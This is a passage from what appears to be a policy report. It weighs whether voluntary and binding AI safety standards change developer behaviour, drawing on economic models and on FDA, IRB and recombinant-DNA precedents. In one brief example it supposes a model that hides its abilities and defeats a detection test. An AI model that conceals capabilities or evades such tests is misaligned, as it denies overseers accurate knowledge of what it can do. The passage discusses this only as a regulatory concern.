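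Together, the three studies are good evidence that a rule covering all firms can reduce entry and, at least for a while, favour the largest firms. They do not isolate the fixed cost of compliance, because some apps may have left when the law made personal data less profitable, which would have hurt them even if the paperwork had cost nothing.

### Exemptions, shared tools and clear rules

Most AI safety laws avoid the GDPR's breadth by exempting small developers. Under California's revenue threshold, the laboratory with a $50 million budget would escape the main duties. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations protects it less, because the laboratory could afford enough computing time to reach it. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that computing time would cost about $14 million.

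The exemptions written into the laws work well against direct legal costs. They help less when customers insist on a certificate that the law doesn't require. Exemptions should also have limits, because a small firm's model could help someone build a weapon just as a large firm's could. A threshold based on capability would rightly cover that small firm, and the fixed cost would then be a real problem for it.

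Shared tests could reduce that cost, but there are no good measurements of how much they have saved small AI developers, and the largest firms would probably design the tests.

To address that last problem, Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes that government supervise the writing of standards, that civil society take part, and that regulators enforce the result, while companies keep prices and business plans out of their discussions. Brookings discloses that Microsoft and IBM are among its donors. Supervision would make capture harder but might not prevent it, since a regulator created the closed list of rating agencies.

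Some start-ups support clear common rules. The American Innovators Network is a lobby whose backers include the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, according to Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025). Its *AIN Executive Order Statement* complains that differing laws in 50 states create "barriers few startups can overcome" and welcomes a move towards a national standard. The lobby also argues that clear regulation gives large companies the confidence to buy AI from start-ups. Small developers have more to gain from clear rules because large ones can pay a policy team to interpret vague or conflicting rules.

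Of these replies, the one about clear rules has the best evidence of an effect on firms, though the evidence comes from another industry. In research on medical devices, Ariel Stern found that small firms were less likely to pioneer new kinds of device, and that published guidelines shortened approval times. A small AI developer could hope for similar help only from a public, specific standard.

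## The case that voluntary standards change little or make safety worse

Small developers and free-market analysts worry about common rules because they expect the rules to constrain firms. Other critics doubt that voluntary rules will. Some of them think a voluntary standard mostly records what its signatories already do, so their research doesn't change. Others think a weak standard can leave AI less safe than no standard at all. These claims need different evidence and are hard to reconcile, because a rule that nobody follows can do harm only through false reassurance.

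### Who joins, and what joining costs

Suppose an industry code costs $20 million a year to follow properly, plus $1 million in paperwork. Membership earns a firm $5 million in goodwill from customers and politicians, and nobody inspects the members. A careful firm that already does the $20 million of work gains $4 million by joining and filing the paperwork. A careless firm can file the same paperwork, change nothing else and gain the same amount.

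A careless firm may join a voluntary standard to shield itself from criticism, adopting the policy on paper without changing its work. This is called symbolic adoption. The Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* predicts the same result for corporate AI ethics guidelines, calling them "techwashing" unless outsiders enforce them.

Selection of this kind makes voluntary codes hard to judge. Members will look safer than outsiders if only careful firms join, and may look worse if careless firms join to deflect criticism, even if the code itself has changed nothing. A fair test has to compare the same firms before and after they join. Researchers can do this for the chemical industry's voluntary programme because American factories report their emissions whether or not their owners belong to it, but AI developers publish nothing comparable.

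Whether an AI developer joins a voluntary standard is an imperfect guide to how careful it is about safety. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice, but it delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns.

Penalties would help, but a voluntary body can impose only limited ones because its members can resign. Suppose the body in the example catches half of the members that don't comply and fines them $10 million each. The careless firm now expects to lose $1 million from its membership, so it resigns rather than spend $20 million on safety work. It couldn't escape a legal fine by resigning, so with the same odds of detection, a fine of more than $40 million would make it comply. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would fall well short unless the state could prove dozens of violations. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be enough for any firm with sales above about $1.3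 billion.

Tech Policy Press' *How to avoid repeating the self regulatory fallacy with AI* calls pledges without penalties a "handshake agreement" that companies will probably break. Companies may keep promises that cost them little, but those are also the least likely to change their research.

Vague wording makes it even easier for firms to use a standard as cover. When rivals draft a text by consensus, each can resist phrases that would cost it money, so the final text may require only what they all already do. The White House accord's signatories are to monitor alignment "around critical areas", and even a well-funded inspector would struggle to show that a firm had broken that promise. Brookings cites an older example, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 declaration whose signatories include Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican. Brookings calls such efforts commendable but asks for an enforceable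 agreement that applies the same standards to everyone.

### Standards usually follow the leaders

Even a precise standard may have little effect on leading firms, because committees tend to collect methods those firms have already developed and pass them on to the rest of the industry. Cihon, who supports AI standards, appears to have conceded this point in his comment under O'Keefe and colleagues' essay.

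Suppose a leading developer invents a good test for whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a committee writes it into a standard two years later. Other firms now have to run the test, which is a gain. But the leader was already running it, and may since have built models that can defeat it.

This matters more in AI than in an industry where the worst dangers come from firms that lag behind, because the leading AI developers are usually the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability. OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra's hacking skills before any common standard set a threshold for them. A standard that reliably improved the tenth-best laboratory would not have affected that decision.

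Cihon thought the problem could be overcome. He suggested a dedicated standards body that drew on people concerned about alignment, though he recognised that using a standard to lead firms would be unusual. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would at least include leading developers. But they would be writing rules for themselves and would face the same temptation to agree on what they already do.

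Higher minimum safety standards can still help indirectly. Followers eventually build models as capable as today's best, and a leader has less reason to skimp on safety if it knows its followers can't.

### What the critics of self-regulation want

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in August 2026 that he was dumbfounded by the voluntary measures the White House and the industry were preparing. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he asked in an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). "No, thanks!" He wants mandatory reviews of any AI system that someone could use to design the molecules for a pandemic. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he also wants new national institutions and an international body that borrows from nuclear inspection and aviation regulation.

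Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, said in September that laboratories could not keep "marking your own homework" for another 10 or 20 years. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody. He doesn't necessarily want tests before release, and he called the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" because lawmakers added rules for generative AI to a bill they had proposed before ChatGPT existed. He and Gates agree that voluntary promises are not enough, but Gates would go much further in replacing them.

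Both men objected to firms judging themselves, and there are ways to prevent that without a government regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control. An independent auditor could expose firms that adopt a standard only symbolically, but it would help much less if the standard itself were lax.

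Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more detailed case for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He first defends the softer approach his company used to favour. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use that evidence to write stricter, better-aimed rules.

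Amodei thinks the time for those rules has come. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, and would add safeguards against political favouritism.

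Anthropic could afford those tests more easily than a small rival, so the suspicion of regulatory capture applies to this proposal too. But the argument about timing does not depend on his motives. If the risks were too poorly understood for strict rules in 2023 but are well enough understood now, a voluntary standard was a reasonable start but is no longer enough.

Amodei's proposal would still leave much research unrestricted. The government could block a model's deployment, but a developer could run a dangerous internal experiment long before then. His requirements for security and prompt incident reports would cover some of that earlier work.

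### How a weak floor can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a binding rule can still reduce safety. In their model, one firm builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one firm or both. The model maker then decides how far to raise the model's safety and performance, and the downstream firm can raise both further before selling the product. Buyers pay more for a safer or better-performing product, and the two firms share the revenue.

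In the simplest example, the firms split the revenue equally, each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, and adding s units costs a firm s². With no rule, each firm adds 0.25 units, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to bring the product's safety up to at least 0.4, which is below its current level of 0.5. The model maker knows that the downstream firm must now reach 0.4 however little safety work the model maker does. By doing none, the model maker saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue, so it stops. The downstream firm raises its contribution from 0.25 to 0.4, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

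The table extends the example to stricter rules. A firm's gain is its share of the revenue from safety minus what it spends on safety.

| Rule | Model maker adds | Downstream firm adds | Safety of the product | Model maker's gain | Downstream firm's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
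| Downstream firm must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Model maker must reach 0.5 and downstream firm 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A downstream floor of 0.6 makes the product safer than it would be with no rule, although the model maker still contributes nothing. The downstream firm loses money on safety but stays in business because it also earns money from performance. In this example, the rule backfires only if the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, and a floor below 0.375 changes nothing.

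Laufer's Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* compares the problem to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers may check less carefully because they know the restaurants must inspect everything anyway.

With suitable minimum safety requirements on both firms, the product is twice as safe as with no rule, and both firms earn more. Each receives half the revenue from the other's safety work, so both would gain if both did more. But the model maker can't rely on a promise from the downstream firm, which moves last and would do better to stop early once the model maker had done its part. The model maker expects this and holds back unless a rule holds the downstream firm to its promise.

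Laufer and colleagues prove that minimum safety levels can make a product safer and leave the firms better off when they are slightly above what each firm would have done anyway and safety work neither helps nor hinders performance too much. If safety and performance help each other a great deal, firms may already do enough that a rule leaves them no better off, though it can still make the product safer. Minimums that are too high can drive the firms out of the market.

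### What the backfire result needs

A downstream standard can backfire in this way only if it is enforced. In the model, the downstream firm faces strict penalties for falling below the floor, so the model maker can rely on it to meet the floor. A code that the downstream firm can ignore gives no such assurance. Critics who think voluntary standards are purely symbolic therefore can't also use this result against them, though it could apply to a voluntary standard that large customers insist on.

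For a weak rule to backfire, firms must also have been doing some safety work without it, which in this model means that buyers pay for safety. Buyers don't always do so. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his colleague Robert McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. If AI customers won't pay to prevent rare catastrophes, developers may be doing little prevention work that a weak rule could displace. The backfire is more plausible for ordinary reliability, such as whether a medical summary is accurate.

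The model also assumes that one firm's safety work can replace the other's, since it treats safety as a single number. But as the article in Fast Company Middle East notes, a downstream firm can't easily find weaknesses that it inherits from the underlying AI model. The firm might formally meet the standard without replacing the safety work that the AI model's developer stopped doing, and the true loss of safety would then be larger than the example suggests.

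Competition could counteract this effect, but the proofs cover only one model maker and one downstream firm, so they don't show what would happen if a careless model maker could lose its customers to a rival. Laufer and colleagues did use nearly 50,000 simulated games to test whether the firms could avoid the problem by renegotiating how they share revenue, and some rules still backfired.

The effect doesn't arise when only the model maker has to meet a minimum standard. California's law, New York's law and the safety chapter of the EU's code are all aimed mainly at model makers, so the result is not a good argument against them. It is a better reason for caution about regulating the hospitals, banks and law firms that use AI but not the developers.

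### Faster racing with safer methods

Rules for model makers can lose some of their benefit through risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. A driver with a seat belt may drive a little faster, but the belt usually still does some good. In the model that Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) present in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, competition can completely erase the safety benefit of an AI safety breakthrough.

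In the earlier example of a race between two firms, both chose a speed of one-third when there was no cap, so a third of races ended in an accident.

Suppose someone discovers a method that halves the danger at every speed. If the firms kept to their current speed, the risk would fall to one-sixth. But going faster now adds less danger, so both firms double their speed to two-thirds, and the risk returns to one-third. If another discovery halves the danger again, the firms would want to double their speed once more. But if the maximum speed is 1, they can only go that fast, and the risk falls to one-quarter.

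Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, describes the same pattern. Small improvements in safety may do nothing until firms reach the limit of the performance they can achieve, and after that every improvement helps. This means better methods may help most when developers are reckless, because reckless developers are already near the limit, while careful ones could still go faster.

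Risk compensation can cancel a gain in safety, but it seldom raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement can do so in the model only under restrictive assumptions, and considers this highly unlikely in practice. These models therefore give much stronger support to the claim that a standard may change little than to the claim that it makes AI more dangerous.

A standard that spreads a better safety method works like the discovery in the example, because firms can use it to go faster. Limiting the risk itself leaves them less room to speed up. If the firms had to keep the risk of an accident at 20%, they could run at a speed of only 0.4 after the first discovery. But a limit on risk requires someone to measure the risk, and nobody can yet do that for loss of control. A rule on effort can still be worthwhile, as it was in Gan's simulation, where the extra racing cancelled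 only part of the benefit.

Lowering the risk of disaster might also restart a race that firms had stopped out of fear. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance, and found that cheaper computing power makes them safer only under some conditions. Similarly, a developer that saves money on research decisions because of a common standard could spend it on speed instead of safety.

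There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether the level of risk, people's taste for risk or their position in the race mattered most. Participants chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and the experimenters varied the maximum risk. As the title says, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. This is a reason to worry about a voluntary standard that slows only its signatories, since careful firms could fall behind and be tempted to cut corners. The participants were playing a game, though, and a developer also has lawyers, a board and customers to restrain it.

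### When a voluntary text becomes law

Supporters reply that critics judge voluntary standards too early. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that legislators can't be confident about requiring a practice until it has worked voluntarily. He points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations that later became the basis for federal rules. Cihon also valued standards partly as a precursor to regulation.

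AI firms voluntarily promised safety frameworks at Seoul in 2024, and California later made such frameworks compulsory. A firm that could once have quietly abandoned its own policy now risks a penalty for doing so. Even if the Seoul commitments didn't change any firm's research that year, they may have affected research later by making the California law easier to write.

Lawmakers can copy a voluntary standard's weaknesses into law. California's law, like the Seoul commitments, lets each firm choose its own thresholds. A voluntary standard may also delay a stricter law if legislators take it as a sign that the industry is already managing the risks.

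Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until its developers can prove it safe. He accepts that weaker rules may be easier to pass in the meantime, and describes both their downsides and the ways they could reduce the risk of extinction.

Turning voluntary standards into binding law also takes time, and Amodei thinks there is little left. He wrote in June that policymakers' early actions were at least a year out of step with AI's progress. Six months later, Congress had still not passed a binding safety rule for frontier models.

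## Does shared guidance make it cheaper to decide what research is acceptable?

AI developers do not publish what they spend on deciding whether an experiment or a release is acceptable, so nobody can compare that cost before and after a common standard. The best evidence comes from medical devices, ethics review of clinical trials, and early genetic engineering. Published guidance on medical devices seems to have cut waiting times by months. A shared ethics board saved hospitals time but cost more to run than it saved them in wages. Genetic engineers in the 1970s faced a problem much more like that of AI developers, but although their history is well documented, it includes few figures.

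### Waiting for the first approval

Before selling a high-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker, in the United States, a firm must send clinical evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and get its approval. The FDA gives each such device a product code based on its design and function. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device in a new code spends 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later devices in that code.

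Stern's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), set out an earlier version of the study in full. It covered 847 devices in 249 product codes, with applications filed between 1977 and 2007. Stern compared each pioneer with the first rival to apply after the pioneer's approval, because that rival clearly came second. She controlled for the firm, the medical specialty, the year and whether the FDA had given the device priority. The extra delay fell almost entirely on the first device in a code. Among 693 drugs, she found the reverse, with reviews about 2% longer for each later place in the queue.

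Stern estimated that, at a typical cost of capital for the industry, the delay adds $6.7 million or more to the cost of a device that takes $94 million to bring to market. She also repeats the story of Acorn Cardiovascular, which thought in 2002 that its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval. The FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

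Pioneers might wait longer because the FDA does not yet understand their technology, or because nobody has settled what evidence an application should contain. Shared guidance can fix only the second problem. To separate the two, Stern used cases where the FDA gave a new product code to a device whose technology it already understood. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984, and from 1997 it put some later designs in new codes. If unfamiliar technology caused the delay, the first device in one of these later codes should have moved through review quickly.

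Stern sorted cardiovascular devices into eight families by function, such as stents, heart valves and pacemakers. She then tested whether being first in a family affected a device's wait, controlling for whether it was first in its code. The first device in a code still waited 5.3 to 7.2 months longer, but being first in a family made no measurable difference.

This test is clever but has little statistical power. With eight families, at most eight devices were new in the relevant sense, and the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 months either way. The test could easily have missed a delay of several months caused by new technology. The result is good evidence that something other than novelty slows pioneers down, but much weaker evidence that novelty doesn't slow them down too.

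Her evidence on guidance is more direct. Between 2008 and 2010 the FDA published criteria for four groups of heart devices, covering nine product codes. Approval times fell in all four groups.

| Devices | Average months to approval before guidance | Average months after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Stents for blood vessels | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |
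| Catheter ablation devices | 14.3 | 9.4 |

The FDA may have written guidance for the most popular devices, whose approval might have sped up anyway. Stern therefore matched each device with two similar ones in codes that never received guidance. By her most cautious estimate, guidance shortened approval by 6.1 months, or 41%.

Only 15 devices applied after the guidance came out, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Stern ended her main sample in 2007 because the data would include later applications only if the FDA had approved them quickly. The guidance came out after 2007, so the same problem may exaggerate the improvement.

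Guidance also arrived too late to help the pioneers. The FDA published its criteria for drug-eluting stents six years after the first application, when it had already approved four of the devices. Early applicants in effect funded the work of finding out what the criteria should be. Smaller firms seem to have avoided going first. Among makers of heart devices, financially constrained firms made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on the definition. The gap was statistically weak, significant only at the 10% level under two definitions and not significant at that level under the third.

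Stern measured how long firms waited, which is one part of the burden of getting a decision. She did not measure their staff hours or legal bills, and she chose not to examine whether quicker approval made patients less safe.

### One ethics board for many hospitals

In the US, an ethics committee called an institutional review board has to approve most clinical trials that the government funds. For decades, each hospital in a large trial sent the same plan to its own board. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study in which nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages with their boards, and the study's essential procedures did not change substantially.

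In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute set up a central board for its large cancer trials. A hospital that joined no longer needed a full review of its own, because the head of its local board, or a deputy, could accept the central board's decision. Todd Wagner, a health economist, and his colleagues later compared hospitals that had joined with those that had not, asking staff about the adult cancer trial they had approved most recently. *Central Institutional Review Board (CIRB)* (Mooney, Goldberg and Wagner, 2009) reports that 300 of 498 research staff and 50 of 120 local boards replied.

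At hospitals that used the central board, approval came 34 days sooner. Research staff spent 6.1 fewer hours on each initial review, and board staff spent about 2.3 fewer, though the board staff's saving could be due to chance. The shorter hours and the use of cheaper staff saved $717 per initial review. There was no significant saving on later reviews or on amendments to a trial.

The total cost did not fall. In 2008 the central board cost about $160,000 a month to run, while its member hospitals carried out about 148 initial reviews a month and so saved about $106,000, leaving a net cost of about $55,000 a month. The board would have broken even at about 223 reviews a month, about 50% more. NIH's *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009) said that the board could save money if more hospitals used it. A shared AI standard would likewise save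 money only if enough firms used it, as in the earlier example of five firms splitting the cost of a test.

These sums leave out the value of starting a trial sooner. The deficit was about $370 per review, so the board would have paid for itself if each of the 34 days saved was worth more than $11, which it almost certainly was for a cancer trial. The time saved may be worth far more than the wages in AI as well, since OpenAI treated delay as a serious drawback when it paused its training runs.

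The study relied on staff's memory of their own hours, and hospitals that chose to join may already have been more efficient. It may also have missed a delay that the central board caused. In 2007 the board took a median of 157 days to approve a trial, according to Mooney and colleagues. At the time, no hospital could open a trial until the board had approved it, so members and non-members both waited, and comparing them would not show the delay. The institute then began to run its own review in parallel with the board's, with agreed deadlines. The median for the first nine trials under the new procedure was 45 days.

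Since January 2020, the US government has required single-board review for almost all federally funded research on people at more than one site. *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* says that data on the rule's benefits are scarce and opinion is divided. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* reports that many of the expected benefits had not appeared, and that many investigators felt the rule had moved work around or even added to it. Institutions also lacked the systems to test whether studies were starting sooner.

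In 2021 the University of Michigan Rogel Cancer Center began sending more industry trials to commercial central review boards, hoping to open the trials sooner. Its coordinators reported spending 23% more effort on starting a trial and 30% more on maintaining it than when they used the university's own board. Sibilsky Enselman, Humfleet and Bashllari, in *Commercial vs. Internal IRBs*, point out that the university's other committees still did their own reviews. Staff had to deal with an outside board as well as most of the old local process. This is one centre's experience, but it shows how a shared decision can add work when it replaces only one of several reviews.

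Much of the remaining work comes after approval. *Economic analysis of a single institutional review board data exchange standard* (2022) estimates that adding a hospital to a trial under a single board takes 15.5 hours and costs $1,609, while continuing review takes 36.5 hours per hospital per year and costs $4,110. If these proportions are typical, the cancer board saved time only on the smaller part of the work. The paper also estimates that a common data format would cut 2.5 hours from adding a hospital and 9 from continuing review, so a technical standard might reduce work that a shared ethical judgement did not.

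Switching to a single board is expensive too. The FDA expected its proposed single-board rule to require at least $165 million of spending in at least one year. Some of this cost should fade with practice. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* reports a steep learning curve, but teams that had already been through the process handled it noticeably better. A long-lived network can benefit from that experience. The central board described in *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) has approved 17 stroke studies since 2014, refining its procedures as it went.

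### Sorting experiments by containment

Recombinant DNA technology lets biologists move genes from one species into the cells of another. In the early 1970s some of them feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the danger better. About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and recommended that most of the work go ahead under suitable containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

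Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the guidelines' four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 kept air flowing into the whole laboratory. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

They also defined three levels of biological containment, which depended on the microbe. Most experiments used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. It counted as EK1 when used with approved carriers for the foreign genes. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain so that it would probably die outside the laboratory, for example by making it depend on a nutrient that is rare in nature. They then had to send NIH data on its survival.

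A biologist with a new experiment first checked a list of prohibited work. If the experiment was not on it, she looked up its type in the guidelines, using facts she already knew, such as where the DNA came from and which microbe would carry it. The guidelines gave the levels of physical and biological containment she needed. She then had to check that her laboratory met them and, where the rules required it, get approval. Because the committee had already debated the danger of each type of experiment, each laboratory did not have to repeat the debate. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) lists an alternative, which was to judge every project individually before funding it.

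The committee assigned the levels without being able to measure the danger. Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, described this as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". An AI standards body could also assign levels to risks it can't yet measure, if its members were willing to vote on guesses.

Checking an experiment against the guidelines was slower in practice than on paper. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* reports that scientists did not want local committees second-guessing their experiments and preferred NIH to interpret the rules. Delays followed, and investigators particularly disliked needing NIH's advance approval for every change to a project under way. The British wrote minimum rules and let them develop through individual cases, but they too relied on a central body.

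Local biosafety committees gradually took over more of the work. Fredrickson gives no figure for what they cost. Most universities already had a committee for other laboratory hazards, which must have kept the added cost down. From 1978 each committee needed at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

The NIH guidelines created paperwork, but they saved scientists from the worse problem of having to settle the rules separately in each town. By 1976 the voluntary agreements from Asilomar were losing their hold, and opponents in several towns threatened to get the research restricted or banned locally. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board of residents, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of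 testimony and then recommended roughly the NIH rules with a few additions. Without national guidelines to work from, every town might have needed a review that long.

NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA applied to companies only if they took federal money or worked in one of the few places that had made the guidelines compulsory. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none. In January 1980 NIH added a procedure for companies that wanted to comply voluntarily. They could register experiments, ask what the guidelines meant and get new microbes certified, and NIH promised to protect their trade secrets. Talbot says that many firms submitted information, and the National Academies say that industry and foreign countries applied the guidelines or versions of them. This suggests that firms found the guidelines useful, though some may have complied to keep Congress from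 acting. Nobody seems to have counted the companies that did not take part.

### Relaxing the rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revising within six months. The drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, who would have told them how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. But the guidelines included no procedure for changing them, and NIH had to deal with public hearings, lawsuits and environmental law. The revised rules did not take effect until January 1979, so for two and a half years scientists followed containment levels that many experts believed were too strict.

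The revision lowered the levels for many experiments, exempted others altogether and set up a process for further changes. NIH then amended the rules about every three months. About 80% of studies used K-12, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). From 1980, many of the scientists using it had to notify only their local committee instead of NIH. In July 1981 the NIH advisory committee voted to exempt K-12 research.

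By then the fears looked exaggerated. One scientist quoted by the National Academies counted between 100,000 and a million experiments worldwide without even "a sniffle". Decisions therefore became cheaper after 1979 partly because the work had turned out to be safe, and we can't tell from the history how much of the saving came from that and how much from sorting experiments. But NIH helped produce the evidence of safety by paying for experiments to assess the risks, and every laboratory benefited from the results.

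Lighter rules have had large effects in medical devices too. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* finds that deregulation increased innovation, especially among smaller and less experienced firms, without an increase in severe adverse events. The cost of deciding what research is acceptable may therefore depend more on how much a rule demands than on how many firms share it.

### How far the cases fit AI

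Biologists could sort an experiment before starting it because they knew the strain and the source of the DNA. AI developers know how much computing power a training run will use and roughly what data will go into it, but a dangerous ability may appear only after training. OpenAI had already largely built Astra when tests showed that it might be at the company's Critical level. A table that sorted training runs by size would put some harmless models in the strict categories and miss some dangerous ones.

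Sorting could work better for experiments on an existing model, because their setup is known in advance. The setup includes whether the model can reach the internet, whether it can change its own training code, how closely people supervise it and where its weights are stored. A standard could require stronger isolation when the model has more freedom to act. A research manager who wants to let a model rewrite its own training code could then look up the computing environment she needs.

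She would still have to say how capable the model is, or assume the worst. Always assuming the worst would make the decision easier but compliance more expensive, perhaps by a lot, since monitoring alone takes considerable computing power. A compromise would be to classify an experiment by its setup, then move it up a level if tests during training find a new ability. The EU code's trigger points for evaluation would suit this approach.

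Biological containment is harder to copy for AI. NIH could ask for data on whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory. No such test exists for loss of control, so developers can't certify a model as safe the way NIH certified a microbe.

Central ethics review suits AI research less well. Dozens of hospitals ran the same trial, so one decision could replace dozens, but rival AI developers rarely run the same experiment on the same model. A shared board for AI would mostly face new questions, and firms would have to trust it with their research secrets. Firms can share a method for reaching decisions much more easily than the decisions themselves. The Michigan result is still a useful warning, because a developer that answers to a standards body, an auditor and several governments could easily add reviews without dropping any.

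Stern's result applies most directly where an outside body already controls the timing. The closest equivalent to the FDA's guidance would be for the American government to publish its secret criteria for pre-release model reviews. Those reviews last at most 30 days, so publishing the criteria could not shorten the wait by anything close to six months. Developers might benefit more from knowing in advance whether a planned model would qualify. There is some evidence that the problem extends from hardware to software. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's distinction to medical software and finds that lack of knowledge can keep firms, especially start-ups, out of the market.

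Timing is the most worrying difference. The FDA took six years to publish guidance on drug-eluting stents, and NIH took two and a half to revise its first rules. Frontier developers replace their best models several times in that period. The NIH rules also started out too strict, so the delay in revising them wasted scientists' time but probably harmed nobody. If an AI standard started out too lax and was just as slow to change, firms would spend little on deciding what research is acceptable, but they would decide wrongly.

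### What AI developers would have to record

To find out whether a standard lowers decision cost, each developer would have to keep a log of its decisions, starting before the standard takes effect. For each proposed experiment or release, the log would need:

- staff hours spent on the decision, divided among researchers, safety staff, managers and lawyers
- the number of days from proposal to decision, and how much work stood idle meanwhile
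- spending on tests, outside experts and legal advice
- hours spent interpreting the standard and proving compliance, kept separate from the rest
- the decision, any safeguards it required, and whether anyone later reversed it or an incident followed.

The last item matters because a firm can always save money by deciding carelessly. The standards body would also have to publish its own running costs, because the cancer board appeared to save money until Wagner's team included the cost of running it.

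If a standard saves time, the hours spent deciding what research is acceptable should fall more for decisions it covers than for those it doesn't. Comparing only the hours before and after would mislead, because developers' own AI tools are taking over more of this work anyway. The standard's effect would be easier to isolate if firms adopted it at different dates. Researchers could also use Stern's method to compare unfamiliar experiments that have published guidance with familiar ones that don't, to see whether novelty or missing guidance takes up the time.

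The number of decisions needed is manageable. Suppose a review takes 40 staff hours on average, with a standard deviation of 40 hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall in the average at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 250 decisions from before the standard and 250 from after. For a 40% fall, about the size of Stern's estimate, they would need about 100 of each. No developer releases that many frontier models, but a large one probably approves hundreds of experiments a year. If the planned Standards Authority opens on schedule, its founders have only a few weeks or months left to collect the data from before the standard.

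## Do standards change how much firms spend on research, and on what?

A standard that makes decisions cheaper may free some money for research, but it doesn't determine which research a firm funds. Most of the evidence on this comes from outside AI, and it is stronger for laws and prices than for voluntary standards. American industries spent somewhat more on research after pollution laws raised their costs, and higher fuel prices led carmakers to shift their inventions from petrol engines toward cleaner cars. One study of AI standards found that they greatly increased companies' research spending, but there are good reasons to doubt its estimate, and it can't show whether any of the money went to safety.

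### International AI standards and company spending

In the working paper *Crafting an AI Compass*, Canayaz and Wang (2024) counted 5,456 standards published since 1972 by international committees that the US government had identified as important for AI. ISO runs nearly all of these committees, either alone or jointly with its sister body for electrical technology. The standards are voluntary. Canayaz and Wang compared the number of new standards each year from 2017 to 2022 with what companies around the world spent on research as a share of their assets.

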